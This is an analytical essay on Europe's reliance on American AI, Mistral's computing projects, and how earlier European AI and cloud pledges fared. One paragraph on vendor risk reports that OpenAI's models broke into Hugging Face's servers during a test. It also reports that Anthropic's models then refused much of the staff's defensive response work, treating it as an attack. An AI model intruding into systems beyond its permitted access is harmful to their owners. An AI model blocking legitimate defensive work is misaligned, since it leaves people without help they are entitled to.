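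Days later, French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu said "France must have its own tools", according to Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026). The European Commission began assessing the directive and said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

The practical damage was probably limited, since most customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or its competitors' services. The political damage was greater because the United States had shown that it would restrict a commercial AI service that its allies used. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now ask for "business continuity" above all.

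Protection against a cut-off can be expensive. Karine Brunet, the chief operating officer of Capgemini, told Reuters that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more. Suppose a company pays an American provider €10 million a year, and a three-week interruption would cost it €40 million. A European service that is 40% more expensive would cost an extra €4 million a year. On cost alone, switching is worthwhile only if the chance of such an interruption is above 10% a year. Few companies would estimate the chance to be that high for all their software, but a hospital or bank might for its most important systems.

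Downloading an open-weight model is cheaper protection, although the model will become outdated and the company still needs computers to run it on.

Private companies can also withhold help. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused much of the work because their safety rules classed it as an attack. The staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A European company in the same position today could use Large 4 instead, which is a modest improvement.

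### How much do the eight companies rely on American suppliers?

All eight have important American suppliers, partners or customers. How dangerous this is depends on how quickly a cut-off would hurt:

| What comes from the United States | Example | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| AI models used online | Models that SAP offers in its products | At once |
| Cloud services | BMW's use of Amazon | Within hours or days |
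| Machine parts | ASML's light sources from San Diego | Within months |
| Processors | NVIDIA chips in Mistral's data centres | Over several years |
| Capital | NVIDIA's stakes in Mistral and Nokia | Mainly at the next funding round |

Mistral relies on NVIDIA more than on any other American company. NVIDIA makes Mistral's processors, owns shares in the company and is a partner in the planned 1.4-gigawatt campus. The American investors Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures also took part in the September round, as did funds managed by BlackRock, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026).

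Forkast concludes that Mistral's sovereignty comes more from where its data centres are and the law that governs it than from technological independence. That is accurate, but this kind of sovereignty is still useful. Mistral's existing processors would keep working for years if Washington stopped NVIDIA's sales to Europe tomorrow, whereas a European company that Washington cut off from Claude would need another model the same day.

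Mistral also earns money from American dependence on Europe. Landauro and Howcroft reported that Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. The deal will help pay for data centres, but Mistral will not be able to train its models or serve its European customers with any capacity that Microsoft uses.

Mistral even relies on China to some extent. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the models Mistral offers on its own service. Yet Stock questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese models, partly because a developer could alter a model to leak company secrets. Running GLM-5.2 in Europe removes the risk of a sudden cut-off, but not the risk of such tampering.

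SAP works with both European and American AI companies. Besides its partnership with Mistral, it announced one with OpenAI in September 2025 to provide AI to the German public sector. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run the service in Germany on Microsoft technology. German operators would control the data, but the model and much of the software beneath it would still come from American companies.

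In October 2025, NVIDIA agreed to invest $1 billion in Nokia for about 3% of the company. The two companies are adapting Nokia's mobile network software to run on NVIDIA's processors. The small stake gives NVIDIA little power over Nokia. The technical partnership matters more, because Nokia could find it hard to switch processors once its software depends on NVIDIA's.

Airbus began moving its staff to Google's office software in 2018, and BMW uses Amazon's cloud to develop driver-assistance systems. Ericsson depends on American companies mainly as customers. In 2023 it won a contract with the operator AT&T that could be worth $14 billion over five years. It would be reluctant to support any European policy that put this business at risk.

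These ties do not make the pledge hypocritical, because the companies never promised to refuse good American products and would be less competitive if they did. But the ties limit what the projects can achieve. The computing capacity that Mistral and ASML are planning will protect customers against the loss of an American service, but it will not protect Europe against a long halt in deliveries of American chips.

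### Competing at the frontier

Macron and Stock believe Europe can and must build leading general models. Stock called Large 4 "a turning point for Europe" because it lets the continent build on its own models, not only on applications. The signatories of November's appeal for AI money in the next EU budget take a similar view.

A good argument for this position is that a country needs people who can train large models even if it buys most of its AI, because they can judge foreign systems, adapt open ones and build replacements if the country loses access. It will struggle to keep these people unless they have ambitious models to work on.

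Of the four projects described in the press, only the computing project serves this aim directly. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, 20 times the size of the cluster that trained Large 4. If Mistral used all of it for training, and American developers increased their largest clusters fourfold in the same period, Mistral's disadvantage in size would shrink to a fifth of what it is today. But Mistral is selling capacity to ASML, Microsoft and others, so the real improvement will be much smaller.

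If winning means having the world's best model, Europe is very unlikely to win within the 12 to 18 months that Jim Hagemann Snabe mentioned. No project from the summit comes close to the scale needed. A breakthrough in training methods could change this, but nobody can plan on one, and American companies could soon copy it.

A more realistic goal is a European model good enough to take over essential work if American models become unavailable. Mistral Large 4 can already do some of this work, as can DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which score higher and which anyone can download. Mistral's advantage is that European customers may trust it more and can call its engineers when something goes wrong. That could easily matter more to a defence ministry than a six-point difference on an index.

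### Leading in industrial AI

Von der Leyen and Snabe emphasize using AI in factories and in vehicles and other physical products more than developing the most advanced models. Europe could buy general models from abroad or adapt open ones.

Green makes a related argument for staying open to foreign technology. His example is Lovable, a Swedish company that lets people create software by describing it. Lovable became one of Europe's most valuable start-ups while relying mainly on Anthropic's models. Green also cites research from the Bank for International Settlements, which found that adopting AI raised labour productivity in European firms by around 4% in the short run without reducing employment.

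In six European countries, an average of 32% of workers use AI, compared with 43% in the United States. If Europe closed this gap and the additional users became 4% more productive, total productivity would rise by about 0.4%, worth roughly €80 billion a year. The estimate is crude because the 4% is an average for firms and may not apply to individual workers. But €80 billion is over half of the Élysée's highest estimate for all the companies' projects, and Europe could gain it by using models that already exist.

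The car, aircraft and chip projects fit this strategy well. They need much less computing capacity than training frontier models, and the companies have data that American AI developers cannot simply collect from the internet. Mistral has been preparing for such work. In May it expanded into aerospace, automotive and semiconductor engineering, combining language models with physics simulation, w.media reported.

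However, industrial AI may depend increasingly on general models. An engineer could ask an AI agent to set up a simulation, run it, find the fault in a design and try again. Artificial Analysis tests models on comparable scientific work, one of the areas where open models are furthest behind. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks, compared with 13% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If American agents become good enough at engineering, Airbus's competitors could buy much of the expertise that Airbus is trying to build.

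Airbus would still have its private test data, and certification would still require evidence that regulators accept. A sensible industrial strategy would keep that data under European control and make it easy to replace the general model. Airbus could then use the best American agent and switch to Mistral's if the American one became unavailable.

Europe could succeed in industrial AI even if its models never rank near the top. It might, for example, sell the software used to design cars in Detroit and Shanghai. The signs of success would be higher productivity in European factories and growing foreign sales of industrial AI by companies such as Siemens. One danger is that European manufacturers become more productive but American model providers take most of the profit by raising prices once customers cannot easily leave.

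### Making the dependence mutual

Others think Europe cannot become fully independent. Jetten argued in Paris that the United States and Europe need each other, and in September he and Macron wanted Europe to remain indispensable to the rest of the world. On this view, Europe should accept some dependence but make sure a cut-off would harm both sides.

François Bitouzet, the managing director of VivaTech, takes a similar position. He told Reuters that companies should use European technology for the most critical parts of their systems and work with global partners elsewhere. Ana Paula Assis of IBM said that sovereignty was about "having control where it matters", wherever the technology comes from. This definition suits IBM, an American company that sells to European customers, but it is also close to how most large companies already behave.

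Mutual dependence can deter the United States from cutting Europe off only if the loss it expects from European retaliation exceeds what it would gain. That expected loss is the chance that Europe would retaliate multiplied by the damage this would do. ASML makes the potential damage very large, since chipmakers everywhere need its machines. But American officials would have good reason to doubt that Europe would retaliate. If ASML stopped servicing machines at TSMC, Mistral would eventually run short of chips along with NVIDIA. The United States could also hold back the light sources that ASML needs.

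ASML's position in lithography did not prevent the suspension in June. This is only weak evidence that ASML can't serve as a deterrent, because the directive was not aimed at Europe alone and European leaders made no public threat. But it suggests that lithography gives Europe little influence when the US government considers a model a security risk. The MATCH Act would weaken Europe's position further by giving the United States more say over where ASML can sell.

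Ericsson and Nokia might offer more usable leverage. The United States has largely excluded Huawei from its networks, so its operators' main large suppliers are these two and Samsung. Europe could delay some sales or software updates without stopping the world's chip production. But this would hurt two of its own companies, and Samsung would try to take their customers.

The four projects add little to this leverage. Other countries can already design chips, build data centres and simulate crashes, so none of them would be in serious trouble if Europe refused to share the results. The computing project would still help by reducing what Europe would lose in a dispute. A government that can run its hospitals and power grid on European services for six months has time to negotiate.

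Winning would then mean that European companies keep access to the best foreign models on acceptable terms, even when relations with the United States are bad. Governments could test their readiness by asking essential services to work without American AI for a day and recording what fails.

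## What became of earlier European AI pledges?

European leaders have announced large sums for AI and cloud computing before. By late 2026, companies had visibly built only a small part of what the leaders had announced. The largest totals are the hardest to check because they combine firm contracts with plans and hopes.

| Promise | Who made it | How much was new money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
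| Gaia-X, 2019–2020 | French and German governments, with companies and research institutes | No fund for building data centres | Common rules and a compliance service |
| €109 billion for France, February 2025 | Mostly private investors, announced by Macron | Unclear, but at least €1.2 billion was old | Some building, one €10 billion project dropped |
| InvestAI, €200 billion, February 2025 | European Commission | First EU money came from existing programmes | No gigafactory contracts awarded |
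| EU AI Champions Initiative, €150 billion, February 2025 | International investors | Unknown | No public breakdown by investor |
| Berlin summit, over €12 billion, November 2025 | Companies, announced by Chancellor Merz | Unclear | Too early to judge |

These sums overlap. InvestAI's €200 billion includes the €150 billion from the Champions, and a data centre in France could count towards both the Champions' total and Macron's.

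### Gaia-X

The French and German governments started Gaia-X in 2019 to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. BMW, SAP and Siemens were among its founding members. An interviewee told Data Center Dynamics that the original idea was "Airbus, but for the cloud market". ITPro's *Gaia-X* reports that at the launch in 2020, German economy minister Peter Altmaier said the project would let Europeans "assert ourselves in the world".

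Gaia-X writes common rules for cloud services that other companies run, and does not run a cloud itself. Forrester's *Gaia-X Is Back, But Only Adoption Will Signal Success* explains that providers can use the Gaia-X Digital Clearing House to show that they comply, and customers can then find them in a catalogue that lists their level of compliance. This makes providers easier to compare, but it doesn't add servers or require anyone to buy from a European company.

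Forrester's earlier assessment, *Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud*, found that the project had not brought any production-ready services to market. ITPro described slow decisions and fights between members who were unclear about the goals. Gaia-X also admitted the large American providers whose dominance it was supposed to contest. *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026) examines this paradox. According to an interview published by the AI Now Institute, competition rules required the association to admit these providers.

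Gaia-X's chief executive, Ahle, denies that it failed and argues in *Gaia-X Lives* that it is already showing results. When berthub.eu's *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned* called it harmful and expensive, the organisation replied that the plan was never "An EU Cloud". That defence is reasonable if the aim was to write standards, but it is less convincing as an answer to the politicians' promise, since European providers' share of their home cloud market has not recovered from its fall to 15%.

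The best result may be Catena-X, the car industry's data network, which follows Gaia-X's principles. Unlike Gaia-X as a whole, it had likely users from the start, because carmakers could ask their own suppliers to join, and it had a company, Cofinity-X, to run services on it.

### The €109 billion for France

Macron announced the €109 billion at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris that he co-chaired with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. A summit speech published on Vie publique, a French government website, described the sum as private French and foreign investment that was now "confirmed".

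Most of the total depended on a few investors. The United Arab Emirates planned to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a data-centre campus, and the Canadian firm Brookfield promised €20 billion, according to Desmarais's *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*. Fluidstack, a London-founded company that rents out AI processors, announced an initial €10 billion. If the Emirati investment is counted at €50 billion, these three pledges come to €80 billion, almost three quarters of the total. The list also included older promises. Reuters noted that Amazon had already pledged its €1.2 billion in May 2024.

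Macron said France would follow the example of Notre-Dame in AI. The Paris cathedral reopened in December 2024, less than six years after a fire. Hallam (2025) quoted him in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*: "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge".

The French state did streamline the procedures. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026) reports that the state identified 63 sites for data centres and that a law of April 2026 lets developers bypass some planning and environmental rules. It also cites a report in La Tribune that the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion after ten months. "Secured" probably refers more to agreements and chosen sites than to spending, because the largest projects had barely begun.

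Fluidstack shows that a company can sign an agreement and still withdraw. Two French ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with the company for a one-gigawatt site, with the first phase due to operate in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. Local authorities had selected the project for a site at Bosquel in northern France. In March 2026 Fluidstack reportedly withdrew after winning several larger contracts in the United States, and the authorities reopened the site to other bidders (The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026)). If the €90 billion included Fluidstack's project, a ninth of the "secured" money was lost about three months later.

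The Emirati campus is still planned, but progress is slow. The Emirati fund MGX, Mistral, NVIDIA and the French state investment bank Bpifrance want to build the 1.4-gigawatt project at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. In June 2026, 16 months after the summit, the planners were holding meetings for residents, and the regional environmental authority had called the scale "extraordinary" (Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*). Sixteen months is not long for a €50 billion project, but it is long compared with the life of an AI processor, which may be out of date after four or five years.

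Mistral's own data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel has progressed faster. Mensch had announced a site in that area around the time of the summit. Fluidstack also left a second project south of Paris, which was tied to Mistral and was probably this one. Within two weeks of that news, Mistral completed the loan for its processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel, as Laurent (2026) reported in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. A lender had committed money to a specific site and hardware order, which is much better evidence than being on a list of pledges.

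New announcements can hide slow progress on old ones. In May 2026 the Japanese investor SoftBank promised up to €75 billion for French data centres, more than two thirds of the 2025 total. The promise followed a meeting between Macron and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, who had earlier suggested as much as $100 billion, according to Fortune (2026). France could therefore report rising pledges even in a year when it lost a €10 billion project.

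Building all the promised sites would not necessarily make France more sovereign either. Lahaye found that foreign companies, mainly American ones, own or control most French data centres. The Cloud Act, an American law passed in 2018, allows US authorities to demand data from American companies even when it is stored in France.

### InvestAI and the AI Champions

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the same summit. She said the EU would add €50 billion to the €150 billion from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The EU's share included €20 billion for gigafactories. Fortune (2025) reported that the initial funding for the EU's share would come from existing programmes.

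*From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), an audit for the think tank Open Future, found that the legal and financial structure of the €20 billion facility was still unfinished in June 2026, and that most gigafactory figures were targets. It also found that the Commission had presented an old commitment as new. A 2018 plan had promised at least €1 billion a year for AI from two EU programmes, and the Commission later announced the same annual sum from the same programmes as a milestone in its Apply AI Strategy.

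The EU's 2018 target was €20 billion a year from public and private sources, or €200 billion over a decade. Warso and Keseru call InvestAI's €200 billion a tenfold increase on that ambition, which is misleading because it compares a total with an annual figure. If InvestAI runs for five years, like the Champions' pledge, it would double the annual target.

These totals count investment "mobilised", which includes money the EU does not itself spend. The EU can pay at most 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory, or €680 million for a €4 billion site, but the Commission can count the full €4 billion as mobilised. If the private partners would have built a €3 billion data centre without EU help, the EU's money has added €1 billion of investment, a quarter of the announced figure.

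The EU's Juncker Plan, which began in 2015, used public guarantees to attract private money and aimed for €500 billion of additional investment. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the plan had missed that target and criticised the reported results as overstated, according to FASI's *Overstated investments and additionality to be proven* (2025). In 2024, the auditors also reviewed AI spending and found poor monitoring and no clear investment goal (Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*). They recommended labelling AI spending consistently across EU programmes, but the Commission refused, citing the cost and the burden.

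The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that the EU so far has a network of 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers, along with 13 regional access points. They give researchers and start-ups computing time. But not all of them resulted from InvestAI, because the EU created the programme in 2024 and selected the first sites that December, two months before InvestAI.

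The gigafactories are at an earlier stage. When the Commission opened the bidding in July 2026, it hoped for €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money, but only about €1 billion was committed, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Bids were due on 12 November, with decisions expected in early 2027 (The Good Lobby (2026)). An earlier informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites, but submitting an informal proposal costs a city or company far less than financing a site.

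The Champions' €150 billion is even harder to assess. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) names the private equity firms KKR, Blackstone, EQT and CVC among the supporters. European companies endorsed the initiative, but the money was to come from the investors. The investment also seems to have been conditional, because the launch text's passage on the €150 billion begins "When Europe succeeds in creating" a better framework for AI (Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*).

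Later that year a spokeswoman said the investors "stand ready to activate" the sum, but gave Communications of the ACM no further details (*Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*). The initiative has since grown to more than 110 organisations but does not publish how much each investor has allocated, according to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026).

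This secrecy does not show that the investors broke their promise. Private funds rarely publish their plans, and the five years run until early 2030. If the investors spread their money evenly over that time, they would have put about €55 billion into European AI by the Tech Creators summit. Mistral's two big funding rounds in that period raised €4.7 billion, less than a tenth of that amount, and much of the money came from ASML, Samsung and others outside the original group. Hundreds of smaller deals could make up some of the difference. Without a list of deals, outsiders cannot tell how much, or separate new investments from those the funds would have made anyway.

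### The Berlin summit

German chancellor Friedrich Merz said that companies had pledged more than €12 billion at the digital sovereignty summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025 (AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025)). The 18 partnerships presented there accounted for only about €1 billion.

Most of the rest may come from an AI data centre that the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl, was planning in Lübbenau, in eastern Germany, for €11 billion to €13 billion. European Cloud listed the plan on 17 November, the day before the summit. €11 billion plus €1 billion makes €12 billion, so Merz may well have included the project, although the sources do not confirm this. If he did, the summit mainly publicised an investment that one company had already decided to make.

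There is too little evidence for a comparison with the French and EU promises. The Lübbenau project has a named site and a planned capacity of up to 200 megawatts, and its owner has a large retail business that can use some of the computing. These are good signs, but a project of that size needs several years.

The French and German governments also announced that they intended to set up a partnership with Mistral and SAP to improve public services, Science|Business reported. Their most visible success so far is a delay to parts of the AI Act, which they asked for in Berlin and the EU agreed to within months. Like France's faster permits, this was a change to rules, which governments control. Governments have been less successful at getting companies to spend the sums that ministers announced.

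### Why some projects went ahead

On its own, a named site is weak evidence that a pledge will be kept. Fluidstack left Bosquel even though the project had a site, a signed memorandum and political support.

A grid connection is a better sign, because a data centre cannot run without one, but companies also reserve power that they do not use. The French grid operator RTE reported that eight data centres connected to its network since 2016 had contracts for 800 megawatts and used only 120, or 15%. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) describes this as a kind of artificial reservation of the grid. Part of the gap is normal, since operators fill their buildings gradually and keep spare capacity. Still, less computing may follow than a signed connection agreement suggests, and unused reservations can delay other projects.

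Customers seem to matter more. Fluidstack moved towards the United States because it had won contracts there. Mistral needed processors to train its own models, which gave it a reason to continue at Bruyères-le-Châtel. It then found outside customers for its later sites, including Microsoft. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) presents Microsoft's commitment as more revealing than the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September. The contracts are a reason to expect construction, but those sites are not finished and the contracts do not guarantee that they will be.

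It also helps to have one company that will lose money if the project stalls. Mistral must repay its loan whether or not the data centre opens on time. Nobody had a comparable stake in Gaia-X, whose members could disagree about the rules and carry on with their existing businesses.

Size could explain some of these differences just as well. Bruyères-le-Châtel is a 44-megawatt site, while Bosquel and Fouju were each meant to reach at least a gigawatt. Smaller projects need less money and fewer permits, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of size from that of customers or clear ownership.

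The projects most likely to go ahead are those a company needs anyway, so the summit probably did little to bring them about. Mistral, for example, would have wanted a data centre without the AI Action Summit. A promise made only because a president asked for it may add more if it succeeds, but it is more likely to fail.

By these standards, the computing project of Mistral and ASML is the safest part of the 2026 pledge, and perhaps the part that depends least on it. The chip design centres are riskier because four companies have promised to create them and none has publicly taken responsibility for the result.

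### Airbus, and why it was different

Airbus, the success that European politicians most like to cite, was also a joint project of companies that could not match an American rival alone. France, Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop a wide-body airliner, the A300. Britain pulled out in 1969, but the British wing maker Hawker Siddeley stayed and invested its own money. French and German manufacturers formed Airbus Industrie in 1970, and the A300 entered service with Air France in 1974.

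The partners had one product to build and divided the work clearly. French factories made the cockpit, German ones made much of the fuselage and Hawker Siddeley made the wings. If one partner failed to deliver, there was no aircraft to sell, whereas Gaia-X never had such a simple test of whether its members had delivered.

Governments also paid for much of the development through loans that Airbus repaid from sales. A government that lent €1 billion and collected €2 million on each aircraft would recover its money after 500 sales, before interest, and take a loss if the aircraft sold badly. The loans shared the risk without requiring companies to find all the capital first. The United States objected to the terms for decades, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed it to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in response.

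Airbus's first customers were state-owned airlines, but they were not enough. In the mid-1970s it went more than a year without a new order. It broke through after lending four aircraft to the American airline Eastern, which liked them and ordered 23 in 1978. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built in the same period, also had government money and excellent engineers, but only Air France and British Airways flew it in regular commercial service, with 14 aircraft between them.

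Airbus did not insist on European parts either. The first A300s used engines from the American company General Electric, because the partners cared more about selling the aircraft than about making every component. This is a useful precedent for Mistral's use of NVIDIA processors, although Airbus did not have to worry that its engines would be obsolete in a few years.

The chip design centres could reproduce some of these conditions. BMW and Airbus would be customers as well as partners, and a chip for a car or an aircraft can stay in production for a decade or more. The centres would still need someone in charge and an agreement on who pays.

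General AI models are a much worse fit for the comparison with Airbus. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding, and it kept building versions of the A300 until 2007. Mistral's Large 4, by contrast, was already behind several rivals in the month it was released.
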